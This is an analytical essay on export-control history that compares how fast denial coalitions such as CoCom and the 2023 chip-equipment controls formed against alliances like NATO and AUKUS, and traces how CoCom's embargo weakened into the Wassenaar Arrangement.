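| Stage | AUKUS | Months since first approach | Chip equipment | Months since reported DUV request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach or request | March 2021 | 0 | June 2022 | 0 |
| Political agreement | September 2021 | 6 | January 2023 | 8 |
| Agreed plan, or all partner rules in force | March 2023 | 24 | September 2023 | 15 |

AUKUS reached political agreement two months faster than the chip coalition. That difference is small because both starting dates are uncertain, each resting on one politician's account of a confidential conversation. Counted from the October 2022 rules, the chip coalition took under four months, less than AUKUS, but AUKUS has no equivalent event to count from. The American rules came four months after the reported request, and starting the AUKUS count four months after the first approach would reduce it to only two months.

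The chip coalition was clearly faster after the agreement, taking seven months against 18 for AUKUS. However, a plan to supply nuclear submarines is far more complicated than a list of restricted machines. According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Agreement*, the agency that manages the project was created in July 2023. The plan put the first submarine deliveries in the early 2030s, while the Dutch and Japanese rules restricted sales as soon as they took effect.

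In both AUKUS and the North Atlantic Treaty, the country making the request wanted its partners' help and was ready to give something up for it. For AUKUS, Australia was ready to give up an order for 12 French submarines. With chip controls, Washington was asking its partners to give up sales.

### What research on alliance negotiations adds

In *Arguing about Alliances* (2019), the political scientist Paul Poast finds that governments negotiating an alliance usually reach agreement if they already have similar ideas about whom they might fight and how. If their plans differ, the result depends on whether they have attractive alternatives, such as another ally or acting alone. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Kim objects that the military plans of a weak or desperate government may hardly matter. Japan, for example, negotiated its 1951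 security treaty with the United States while under American-led occupation.

The same reasoning fits export controls fairly well, although Poast did not write about them. In 1948 the Americans and Europeans disagreed about which goods to withhold, and the Europeans had the attractive alternative of continuing to sell. They had no comparable alternative to American military protection.

Of 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, 127, or 41 per cent, ended without an alliance. Failures make up about half of the narrower sample in Poast's book. Pollmann (2023), in *The Political Origins of Alliances*, compares eight successes with six failures, but chose the cases to study their causes, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often talks fail. Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) finds that between 1860 and 1945, offers of trade cooperation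 substantially raised the chance of agreement. Nobody has a similar count of failed denial coalitions, so we can compare how long successful alliances and coalitions took to form, but not how likely governments are to succeed in forming them.

Poast's studies examine whether talks produced a treaty, not how many months they lasted, so they provide no average to compare with CoCom or the chip coalition. They do include cases much faster than NATO. One is the Anglo-American talks of 1941, which Fuhrmann and colleagues mention as an example of partners with compatible plans. These talks led to the Declaration by United Nations, a wartime alliance that 26 governments had joined by 2 January 1942, less than four weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 2022, the last of the original partners' rules restricting exports to Russia followed the American rules by about five weeks. In both cases,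 officials had done much of the preparation beforehand. War, or the near certainty of it, seems able to speed up either kind of agreement.

### Is signature a fair mark?

Comparing the signing of an alliance with the creation of a committee such as CoCom may be unfair, because export controls need no ratified treaty. Britain began licensing strategic goods in April 1949, before CoCom existed. That was 13 months after the Cabinet decision in Washington and the same month the North Atlantic Treaty was signed. The treaty took effect four months later, so on this view the coalition was working before the alliance was in force.

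This argument has some force, but one partner's controls are not yet a coalition, because suppliers elsewhere can still replace the withheld goods. And if informal steps count for controls, they should count for alliances too. The closest counterpart to the unpublished chip understanding of January 2023 is the secret agreement to have a treaty, reached at the Pentagon in 1948 in about two weeks. Only three governments took part and the Senate could still have rejected the treaty, so the alliance should not be dated from then. But counting unsigned agreements in both cases does not make the denial coalition look faster.

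Avoiding ratification also saved less time than one might expect. The North Atlantic Treaty took effect 142 days after signature. During that time, the Senate rejected three reservations and approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13, according to Countable's *On This Date*. The Netherlands and Japan took 217 days to turn their understanding into rules in force, although neither parliament held a ratification vote. American politics delayed the treaty for about as long before signature as after it. Robert Lovett, the senior American at the July 1948 talks, said that any result would have to go to Congress and that a leak during the election campaign could endanger the whole effort, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948).

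### Does the chip coalition owe its speed to older alliances?

The Netherlands and Japan were American allies long before anyone asked them to restrict chipmaking equipment. The National Archives' *The North Atlantic Treaty* records that the Dutch foreign minister signed the treaty in 1949. Japan signed a security treaty with the United States in 1951 and a revised one in 1960. If those alliances made the 2023 understanding possible, the eight-month figure excludes most of the work behind it. NATO's founders had cooperated in the Second World War, but the United States had not made a peacetime military alliance with a European power since 1800, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

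CoCom's membership supports this argument. Of the 15 members that the Commerce Department listed in June 1955, 14 belonged to NATO, and the other, Japan, had its own treaty with the United States. Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952 and CoCom the following year. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of both. West Germany is an exception because it joined CoCom in 1950 and NATO only in 1955, but it was still under Allied occupation when it joined CoCom.

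An alliance is not enough to produce a denial coalition, though. America's closest allies refused to support its pipeline embargo in 1982. The Netherlands had been an ally for almost 70 years when the EUV talks began in 2018, yet reaching the wider understanding still took more than four years. An alliance is not always necessary either, since neutral Switzerland joined the controls on Russia within six weeks. Old alliances probably shorten negotiations because officials already know and trust each other, share intelligence and have other business together. Adding 70 years to the chip coalition's formation time would make no sense, because governments did not spend those years negotiating export controls.

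AUKUS is a better comparison for the chip coalition, mainly because it also rested on old alliances. By that comparison, the coalition was no faster to reach agreement. CoCom is the better match for NATO, but it had help that NATO's negotiators did not, because the North Atlantic Treaty was already in force when the Consultative Group first met.

### When does each begin to work?

An alliance can begin to deter an enemy as soon as it is signed, whereas a technology control has no effect until national rules are in force. NATO's members had no treaty obligation to defend each other until 24 August 1949. But Hickerson's aim was to convince the Soviet Union in advance that an attack on Western Europe would bring in the United States, and signing the treaty could help to do that even before the Senate approved it. Moscow may have known of the planned treaty earlier still, because Donald Maclean,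 a British diplomat who took part in the July 1948 talks, was a Soviet spy.

Announcing a control weakens it by giving the target time to stock up. The date of agreement is therefore a poor measure of when a denial coalition starts to affect its target. The later dates are better measures, and using them adds seven months to the chip coalition's formation time and four to CoCom's.

The allies also needed forces to back the promise they made in 1949. The British field marshal Bernard Montgomery, appointed in 1948 to lead the Brussels Treaty's commanders, reported that the troops available might hold the tip of Brittany for three days. According to Achilles, the allies began building NATO's permanent organisation only in about 1950. If an alliance is dated from when it could defend its members, NATO's date is much later than August 1949, and CoCom might have formed faster. By contrast, Kim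 argues that American and British officials initially treated military capabilities as secondary because they were more worried about Soviet political pressure than about an invasion. If they were right, the date of signature is close to the one that matters.

### Which comparisons favour the denial coalition

Each range below reflects two possible starting dates. NATO's are the British letter of January 1948 and the Pentagon talks that March, and CoCom's are the Cabinet decision and the order to open talks.

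| Start and end of the count | Denial coalition | Months | Military arrangement | Months | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request or talks to agreement or signature | CoCom | 17–22 | NATO | 12–15 | NATO |
| First request or talks to common lists or treaty in force | CoCom | 21–26 | NATO | 17–19 | NATO |
| First request to agreement | Chips, from June 2022 | 8 | AUKUS | 6 | AUKUS |
| First request to rules in force or agreed plan | Chips, from June 2022 | 15 | AUKUS | 24 | Chips |
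| First request or talks to agreement or signature | Chips, from June 2022 | 8 | NATO | 12–15 | Chips |
| First request or talks to rules or treaty in force | Chips, from June 2022 | 15 | NATO | 17–19 | Chips |
| First request or talks to agreement or signature | Chips, from late 2018 | 49–52 | NATO | 12–15 | NATO |

Denial coalitions do not always form faster than military alliances. In the one case where the same governments attempted both at once, the denial coalition was not faster. Three countries that were already allies did agree to restrict chipmaking equipment, and put the rules in force, in less time than it took to found NATO, but only if the count starts with the reported request of June 2022. If it starts with the EUV talks of 2018, the founding of NATO was three to four times as fast.

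## Why do some denial coalitions form faster than others?

The coalition against Russia formed within months because its members already feared Russia and had agreed on a plan before the invasion. That does not explain the chip-equipment coalition, since the Netherlands faced no direct threat from China. In that case, the short list of goods and American pressure probably mattered more, though the pressure is hard to measure. Existing legal powers and a lead state that gave up its own sales first helped some coalitions, but slow and failed attempts had these advantages too.

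| Coalition or supplier group | Governments at the start | Months to agreement | Counted from | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Russia | 33 | 4–5 | Start of US planning | Invasion of Ukraine, foreseen |
| Chip equipment | 3 | 8 | Reported DUV request | None |
| Australia Group | 15 | 15 | UN report | Chemical weapons used against Iran |
| CoCom | 7 | 17 | US order to open talks | Several in 1948 and 1949 |
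| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | 20 | Indian test | Indian test |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | 53 | US directive | None |

Six cases can rule out an explanation that claims to cover everything, but they can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Does it help to have few suppliers?

The largest coalition in the table formed fastest and a group of only seven formed slowest, even though a lead state has fewer governments to persuade when there are fewer suppliers.

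*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) presents a formal model that suggests why size and speed don't go together. In the model, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members each contribute a great deal, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition. This fits the American cases if "large" means having a large share of the relevant trade. American firms dominated several kinds of chipmaking equipment, so Washington needed only two partners to restrict it. But the United States supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's imports, so it needed dozens of partners for the Russia controls. The model also predicts that a large leader will build institutions, but the chip coalition has none.

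When there are few suppliers, each one is also harder to replace. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a "chokepoint effect", in which a state that controls a hub in an economic network can cut its rivals off from it. The state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Their main examples are financial messaging, where the United States and its allies could cut a country off if they agreed, and the internet, where Washington lacked the institutions to do so. They exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. One of his examples is Nvidia, which has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips.

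For chipmaking equipment, this theory better explains when Washington needed a coalition than how quickly it got one. No foreign company could replace American firms in the eleven types of equipment listed in October 2022, so the United States could restrict those immediately. But the American audit apparently left EUV machines outside Washington's jurisdiction. The Dutch government controlled that chokepoint, and the Americans had to spend months persuading it.

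### What was the partners' consent worth?

A ban delays its target only until someone replaces the missing goods. Ignoring stockpiles and smuggling:

Delay = the shorter of (time another supplier needs to replace the goods) and (time the target needs to replace them itself)

In 2023 CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. On that estimate, an American ban by itself would have delayed China by one or two years. If "decades" means 20 years, Dutch and Japanese participation would have added another 18 or 19. The table shows how much that result depends on China's own abilities.

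| Time China needs alone | Delay from a US-only ban | Delay if both partners join | Value of their consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1–2 years | 20 years | 18–19 years |
| 5 years | 1–2 years | 5 years | 3–4 years |
| 2 years | 1–2 years | 2 years | 0–1 year |

Even if CSIS overestimated China's difficulties by a factor of four, the partners' consent would have at least doubled the delay. It would have added little only if China could replace the machines almost as quickly as the partners could.

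CSIS wrote of help from the Netherlands *or* Japan. If either country alone could have filled the gap, one partner's consent was worth almost nothing until the other agreed. If the Dutch had joined without Japan, China would still have waited only a year or two. Each partner therefore had good reason to wait until it knew what the other would do, and Washington had good reason to settle with both at once, as it did in January 2023.

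The same estimate implies a deadline for forming the coalition. Both partners' rules were in force 329 days after the American controls, about five weeks sooner than CSIS's shortest estimate of how long backfilling would take. If the governments had taken 22 months to agree, as CoCom's did after American licensing began, replacements might already have been on sale. But the deadline was probably less tight than this suggests. The talks themselves may have discouraged backfilling, because a company would hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a new product while its government was discussing a ban on selling it.

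### How much leverage did American aid give?

In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade (exports plus imports) with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the aid was worth less than the trade. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from Adler-Karlsson's history, as cited in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

| Year | Economic aid | All aid, including military | Trade with Eastern Europe | All aid ÷ trade |
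|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6,276 | 6,276 | 1,844 | 3.4 |
| 1951 | 2,268 | 2,872 | 1,756 | 1.6 |
| 1953 | 1,265 | 4,132 | 1,700 | 2.4 |
| 1955 | 464 | 2,008 | 2,458 | 0.8 |

By 1952, economic aid alone had fallen below the value of trade. After that, most aid was military, and cutting it would have weakened the defences Washington was trying to build up.

Bown argues that this dependence made early agreement in CoCom easy and tilted the lists towards American interests. The dates and lists don't fit this argument well. The allies took 17 months to agree on a committee, and in November 1949, when American leverage was at its height, the embargo list had only 86 items. Two years later the ratio of aid to trade had halved, but the list had grown to 270 items, mainly after the Korean War began.

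In 1949 American aid was seven and a half times Western Europe's entire exports to the east, and Washington wanted to stop only some of those exports. A government that expected to lose its aid would easily have chosen to give up the trade. The allies' resistance suggests that they doubted Washington would carry out its threat to cut aid. They had good reason to, because a cut would have damaged the recovery that the aid was paying for.

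Mastanduno's account of American leadership puts more weight on persuasion and restraint. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, he judges that winning allied support was by far the hardest task facing American officials, harder than getting their strategy accepted at home. According to his later article with Lind, Washington generally accepted the allies' preference for a shorter list in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and negotiated with them over better enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s. This kind of leadership may get a coalition started sooner, because partners have less to object to, but the lead state has to settle for a narrower embargo than it wants.

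### The Battle Act and the foreign direct product rule

In 1951 Congress tried to make the threat to cut off aid more credible. The Battle Act, named after Representative Laurie Battle, required the United States to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security. Some senators wanted to remove that discretion, but Senator John Sparkman helped win the vote for Battle's bill.

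The United States never used the law to cut off a country's aid. When an ally wanted to sell an embargoed item, CoCom could approve an exception, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid. American officials could therefore satisfy Congress without punishing an ally. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the absence of penalties does not prove every ally complied. The law may still have deterred some sales, because the State Department's annual reports to Congress listed the countries, goods and values involved.

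CoCom's members had approved their lists more than a year before the Battle Act passed, so the act can't explain how quickly CoCom formed. The Marshall Plan law of 1948 included a clause on export controls, but it did not produce quick agreement either.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act against a single foreign company without the consent of that company's government. Under the Battle Act, the United States could punish a government only by withdrawing aid.

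The October 2022 rules did not apply this power to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, but both governments knew that Washington might extend it. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to its controls only "under significant duress" and that there were "hammers in the background". This is the most direct evidence that American leverage sped up the chip coalition, but it comes from one unnamed American, and the Dutch cabinet had adopted its own framework for judging such exports in 2020.

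Using the rule also has drawbacks. Foreign manufacturers may remove American parts from their products to escape American licensing. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where similar restrictions accompanied a fall in American firms' world market share from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Bown discusses a 1988 law that let Washington penalise foreign companies for breaking CoCom's rules, and argues that harsher penalties would make allies less willing to add new products to the list.

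### Does a shared shock speed things up?

A shock speeds up a coalition most when governments have already decided how to respond. Governments turned a prepared package into rules within days of the invasion of Ukraine, whereas the nuclear suppliers had no plan ready when India tested its explosive. The Berlin blockade began two months before Washington ordered talks on export controls in August 1948, yet CoCom's members did not approve common lists until May 1950.

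Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union frightened CoCom's members more than China frightens today's chip suppliers. They also note that trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of CoCom countries' overall trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. Counted from the June 2022 request, the chip coalition formed in less than half the time CoCom took, although both points suggest it should have formed more slowly.

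The best explanation is probably that the chip controls were much narrower. CoCom's founders argued over hundreds of items that affected much of their industry, but the Dutch rule covered a few kinds of machine, and officials expected only 24 applications at the start. Total trade with a target can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a narrow control. Total trade matters more if the target retaliates by restricting other goods, as China has done with exports of critical minerals.

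How much each partner feared China doesn't explain the order in which they acted either. The Dutch announced their rule before Japan did, even though Japan has a territorial dispute with China and the Netherlands doesn't.

### Do existing legal powers matter?

Legal powers mostly affect the time between an agreement and the rules that carry it out. Japan and the Netherlands saved time in 2023 by using existing laws. CSIS thought this was especially convenient for the Dutch government because it had a thin majority.

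Having the power to restrict exports did not make governments agree to do so sooner. British ministers could control exports by order under the 1939 act but did not begin licensing strategic goods until April 1949. Dutch ministers could refuse a licence for an EUV machine, but the Americans needed months to persuade them. Even an awkward procedure can be quick when everyone is willing. New EU-wide controls need the consent of every member state, yet the EU's first measures against Russia took effect two days after the American ones.

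### Does it help if the lead state pays first?

A lead state can show its partners that it is serious by giving up its own sales. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that such a state usually wins cooperation by linking sanctions to other issues through threats or side payments, which partners must find credible. Costly sanctions add credibility because backing down after a public sacrifice would be embarrassing. In 99 cases since 1945, Martin found that costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation.

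That correlation doesn't prove that one state accepting costs first causes others to follow. A state may accept high costs because it already expects others to join. Martin also notes that sanctions may never begin if no state takes the lead, in which case the attempt is missing from the data.

The chip coalition best supports the argument that allies agree faster once the United States has imposed its own controls. The Dutch made no public commitment in the four months between the reported DUV request and the American controls, but they and the Japanese reached an understanding with the United States within four months of the controls. However, the United States also imposed its own controls before CoCom, and its allies took another 22 months to agree to create it.

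The 1982 pipeline dispute is stronger evidence against relying on this method, because Washington barred its own companies first and no coalition followed. American firms lobbied heavily for looser sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that lawmakers would not have supported a trade war with Europe. The United States had also resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union the previous year, which made it harder to justify asking Europe for sacrifices.

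Going first also means that the United States asks its partner to give up more by joining, because the partner's companies can sell more in a market once American companies leave it.

### When does a partner join, delay or defect?

A partner's choice can be written as a simple sum:

Net gain from joining = security gain + (chance of a penalty for staying out × size of the penalty) − lost profit

Lost profit includes profit on sales that a country's companies could have taken from American competitors, and any losses from the target's retaliation. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars a year. No government can price its security this exactly, but officials have to make a rough comparison like this.

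| Situation | Security gain | Expected penalty | Lost profit | Net gain from joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fear of the target | 90 | 10% × 300 = 30 | 100 | +20 | Joins now |
| Weaker fear, first year | 60 | 10% × 300 = 30 | 100 | −10 | Waits |
| Weaker fear, second year, penalty more likely | 60 | 30% × 300 = 90 | 100 | +50 | Joins late |
| The same partner after another supplier resumes sales | 20 | 30% × 300 = 90 | 140 | −30 | Defects |

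In the second row, the partner waits because it has little fear of the target and the expected penalty for staying out is too small to make it join. A year later, it joins only because the lead state has made the penalty more likely. In the last row, another supplier has started selling again, so the ban achieves less, and the target is offering the partner higher prices.

The lead state can also persuade the partner without threats. If it shortens the control list enough to halve the partner's lost profit to 50, and the goods it drops have little military value, the waiting partner gains 40 by joining at once (60 + 30 − 50). The Dutch rule was a similar compromise, since it left older immersion machines uncontrolled. Subsidies can also help. Bown expected American, Japanese and European support for new chip factories to replace some of the equipment sales lost in China.

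A partner may be tempted to stay out of a ban, hoping to enjoy the security while others bear the cost. This works only if the ban would succeed without that partner, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan could count on that for chipmaking equipment.

### Can a coalition form too quickly?

In 1980 President Carter restricted American grain sales to the Soviet Union after its invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later the world's other main grain exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and the coalition began to break up in less than two weeks when Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

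Drezner (2000) uses this case in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* to show how one partner's defection encourages others. He tested several explanations on sanctions imposed between 1914 and 1990 and found that coalitions tend to fail after the agreement, when governments go back on it. Private smuggling was a less convincing explanation, because wider cooperation did raise the cost to the target.

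In his statistical analysis, more cooperation was associated with less success unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, in which case it was associated with larger concessions from the target. His coefficients imply that a broad coalition does only slightly better than one state acting alone if an organisation supports it, and much worse if it lacks that support. Only 24 of the relevant cases had such support, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

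The result may not carry over fully to technology denial. Drezner measured whether targets made concessions, and a target that expects a coalition to collapse can refuse to make any. A denial coalition aims to delay its target, and it can cause some delay even if it lasts only a few years.

Drezner's findings still suggest a reason to accept slower negotiations. An organisation can reassure each member that the others are keeping their promises, and it gives ministers a reason to refuse companies that want to resume sales. CoCom did some of this from 1950, and its decisions applied to all members at the same time. But Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a formal successor aimed at China, because that would force governments to choose sides openly, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join.

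## How quickly did the CoCom embargo lose force?

CoCom's embargo list shrank by 40 per cent within 31 months of its peak in January 1952, and by 59 per cent within six and a half years. The embargo's effect on the Soviet Union probably faded much more slowly. Lind and Mastanduno cite a US Defense Department estimate that in the mid-1970s, 25 years after CoCom approved its first lists, the United States was still 10 to 12 years ahead of the Soviet Union in microelectronics. By the mid-1980s the lead had roughly halved. It is hard to say how much of that lead was due to CoCom, because Soviet industry often made poor use of the foreign technology it did obtain.

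### The cuts of 1954 and 1958

Members made most of the cuts to the list in two reviews. The counts below come from the same series of estimates in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that shows the list's growth up to 1952.

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Change from previous count | Change from January 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1952 | 285 | – | – |
| March 1954 | 265 | −7% | −7% |
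| August 1954 | 170 | −36% | −40% |
| March 1958 | 181 | +6% | −36% |
| July 1958 | 118 | −35% | −59% |
| August 1965 | 161 | +36% | −44% |
| September 1969 | 156 | −3% | −45% |
| September 1972 | 151 | −3% | −47% |
| March 1976 | 149 | −1% | −48% |

The Consultative Group planned the first review in April 1954, nine months after the armistice in Korea. Hughes (1954), the American special representative in Europe, reported that Washington had mostly got the procedure it wanted. Members would go through all three of CoCom's lists category by category and bring the changes into force together, which Hughes thought would give security more weight than the British approach. Canada and Italy backed most of the American position, and West Germany was generally favourable. Denmark wanted as few controls as possible, and Norway sharply criticised the Battle Act, which tied American aid to the embargo.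 Although Washington had mostly prevailed on procedure, the review removed more than a third of the embargo list. The cut might have been deeper under the British procedure.

The new lists took effect on 26 August 1954. The US Commerce Department recorded that the embargo list fell from about 260 items to 170. The list of goods that members could sell only in limited quantities fell from about 90 items to 20, and the list of goods they could sell but had to track fell from about 100 to 60. The three lists together shrank by about 44 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the embargo list alone.

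Members made the cuts partly because they now expected a long period of tension rather than a war, and hoped that ordinary trade might help keep the peace. Western European factories had also recovered enough to have surpluses to sell, and officials thought they could enforce a shorter, simpler list more effectively.

The last reason was credible, because members were also tightening enforcement. Under one procedure, the importing government certified that strategic goods would arrive and be subject to its own export controls. In January 1955 Britain also began to regulate its nationals' sales of listed goods located abroad. A well-enforced list of 170 items could delay the Soviet Union more than a poorly enforced one of 260, so members probably loosened the embargo in 1954 less than the drop in the number of items suggests.

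The second review removed another 63 items between March and July 1958. CoCom did not publish its reasons, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* attributes the changes in the list partly to relations with the Soviet Union and partly to European pressure for more trade. Members made no cuts on that scale for at least 18 years after 1958.

### Britain breaks with the China differential

The 1954 review left the stricter controls on China unchanged. These controls soon became hard to defend, because European members could now sell more goods to Eastern Europe, and some of those goods went on to China. Japan complained that the review had given the Europeans new markets while Japanese firms, which were much closer to China, gained little. In June 1955 the US Commerce Department predicted that other governments would jointly push to relax the China controls once tensions over Indochina and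 Taiwan eased.

In May 1957, after talks among the members failed to produce a compromise, Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. Other members followed, and the China Committee stopped working as a separate body. The stricter controls on China had lasted about 64 months, counted from January 1952, and had continued for almost four years after the Korean armistice. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

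According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines all supported the differential, but none of them belonged to CoCom. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in June 1957 that relaxing controls on China could lead to similar concessions to the Soviet Union. Members made the second large cut to the Soviet list about a year later, though the Europeans had wanted a shorter list from the beginning and hardly needed the precedent of relaxing controls on China.

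### The growth of exceptions

CoCom's members met weekly in Paris to consider exceptions to the embargo, which firms requested through their governments. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970, $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977. The 1977 value was more than 19 times the 1967 value, or about 11 times after adjusting for American inflation.

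Members rejected only 12 of the 1,380 requests for exceptions they considered in 1974, and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, but American firms accounted for about two-fifths of the requests. They led the world in computers, which made up at least half the value of approved exceptions every year from 1973 to 1977. Washington therefore had a reputation as the strictest member, though it also asked for the most exceptions.

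The low rejection rate makes CoCom look more lenient than it was. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. Some of the withdrawn deals may have failed for commercial reasons, but others probably had no chance of approval. Firms also had little reason to apply for exceptions they didn't expect to get.

In one notorious exception to the embargo, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding the small, very precise bearings used in missile guidance. Soviet missiles later became much more accurate. A CIA report of April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), argued that the machines gave the Soviet Union such bearings in large numbers sooner than it could otherwise have made them. But several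 other countries sold slower machines of the same kind, and a few of those would have been enough. Soviet factories could probably also have used their own machines over a longer period, throwing away many faulty bearings. The exception therefore saved the Soviet Union time but did not give it a capability it could not have gained without the sale.

Members could also ignore CoCom's decisions, but they claimed a formal right to sell in the national interest only about a dozen times in its first 30 years. More often, governments kept difficult cases away from the committee and settled them privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

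### What a count of items misses

From September 1969 to March 1976, the embargo loosened mostly through exceptions. The annual value of approved exceptions rose from $19 million to $162 million, while the embargo list shrank by less than 5 per cent.

The list also grew by 36 per cent between 1958 and 1965, although Washington generally accepted its allies' preference for a narrow embargo in those years. Officials probably split broad entries into several precise ones, which raises the count without restricting any more goods. The count can also overstate how far controls loosened. The 1954 review moved and redefined many items as well as deleting them, so goods that left the embargo list could still be under a weaker form of control.

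Technical limits are even more important. In 1978 the US government said that most changes in a list review merely updated technical descriptions to keep up with new technology. Raising the permitted speed of computers could free hundreds of models for sale without removing any item from the list. But if members leave the limit alone, the control becomes stricter every year relative to what Western customers can buy.

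A better measure would be the age of the best product that a target can legally buy. Suppose that in 1975 CoCom had let Soviet buyers have computers no faster than those first sold in the West in 1969, a legal lag of six years. If members had left the limit unchanged until 1977, the lag would have grown to eight years, but the count would have stayed the same. This measure would still leave out exceptions, smuggling and machines the Soviet Union could build for itself.

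### Stricter with Moscow, easier with Beijing

CoCom regained some force in the 1980s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop approving exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first high-level meeting in 25 years, and it held two more, in 1983 and 1985. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (National Academies, 1987) credits these meetings with a more up-to-date list, better licensing and enforcement, and a group of military experts to advise members.

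The members added software, robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, some machine tools and dry docks to the embargo list. Dry docks had become an obvious gap. According to the CIA's 1982 report, the Soviet Union had bought two huge floating docks for civilian use and then handed both to its navy, in 1978 and 1981. They were the only docks in the Northern and Pacific fleets that could service its new aircraft carriers. The members also ended a ten-year argument over computers by removing the less powerful ones from the list.

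The National Academies panel judged the revived CoCom reasonably effective but found serious weaknesses. The worst was trade through third countries, since few members checked who eventually used the goods they sold in the West. The panel also criticised the rule that let any one member block the removal of an item from the control list. Governments that had stopped believing in a control would then pretend to apply it but enforce it badly.

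While members became stricter with the Soviet Union, they relaxed their controls on China. According to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, American officials saw China as a useful counterweight to Moscow and adopted a policy of selling it technology at twice the level allowed to the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1983 the United States put China in the same broad licensing group as Western Europe and Japan, although the most sensitive goods still needed individual approval. By 1985, Gray reports, 95 per cent of American licence applications to CoCom concerned China, and that February the members agreed to process exceptions for China faster. China had faced the strictest controls in 1952 but now faced looser ones than the Soviet Union. It would be misleading to count this as the embargo losing force, because the members had changed their minds about who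 their rival was.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom began cutting its lists again. On 16 November 1993 its members agreed to close it, and it shut on 31 March 1994, 44 years after its first meeting. Lipson (1999) explains in *The Reincarnation of CoCom* that members wanted their firms to compete more freely and thought CoCom gave the United States too much influence. The US government also worried that the embargo was holding back market reforms in Russia and China.

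Members had meant to have a replacement ready when CoCom closed, but it took another 27 months, until 12 July 1996, largely because they disagreed about admitting Russia. The United States wanted Russia to first give up contracts to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran, while the Europeans thought a new body without Russia would have little authority. During the interval, which some people called "NoCom", each government decided for itself whether to keep applying CoCom's rules.

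The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. Under CoCom, one member could block another's sale, but under Wassenaar a member can block only proposed changes to the control lists. The unanimity rule, which had favored the strictest member, therefore began to favor whichever member wanted fewer controls.

Marks describes Wassenaar as essentially a voluntary exchange of information about arms sales. Lipson thinks this underrates it, because members also commit not to supply regions of concern and to consult one another about many exports. But members interpret that commitment for themselves, and they never agreed on a target comparable to the Soviet Union. The embargo had ended as a means of denying technology to a named rival by March 1994.

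### China finds another supplier

China first responded to the embargo by buying from the Soviet Union and its allies. Countries outside the communist bloc accounted for 71 per cent of China's trade in 1950 but 26 per cent in 1954, according to a later CIA analysis cited by Gray. According to Chinese figures, the Soviet Union alone accounted for 54.8 per cent in 1952, the year the differential began. Soviet help between 1953 and 1957 included support for 166 industrial enterprises and ten loans totalling 1.27 billion roubles.

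China's leaders had chosen to "lean to one side", towards Moscow, before the differential existed, so the embargo was not the only cause of their alignment. A US National Security Council paper from early 1949, NSC 41, had argued against severe restrictions because they would leave China more dependent on the Soviet Union. The Korean War then made such caution politically difficult.

Soviet supplies were a poor substitute for embargoed goods. Stalin thought China's plans were too ambitious and urged China to cut its growth target from 20 per cent to 15. Moscow delayed orders for military equipment, refused to help with an aluminium factory in Guizhou and a steel plant in Wuhan, and expected rubber and important minerals in return for its aid. By October 1956, Premier Zhou Enlai was telling colleagues to seek Soviet aid but stop believing they could rely on it.

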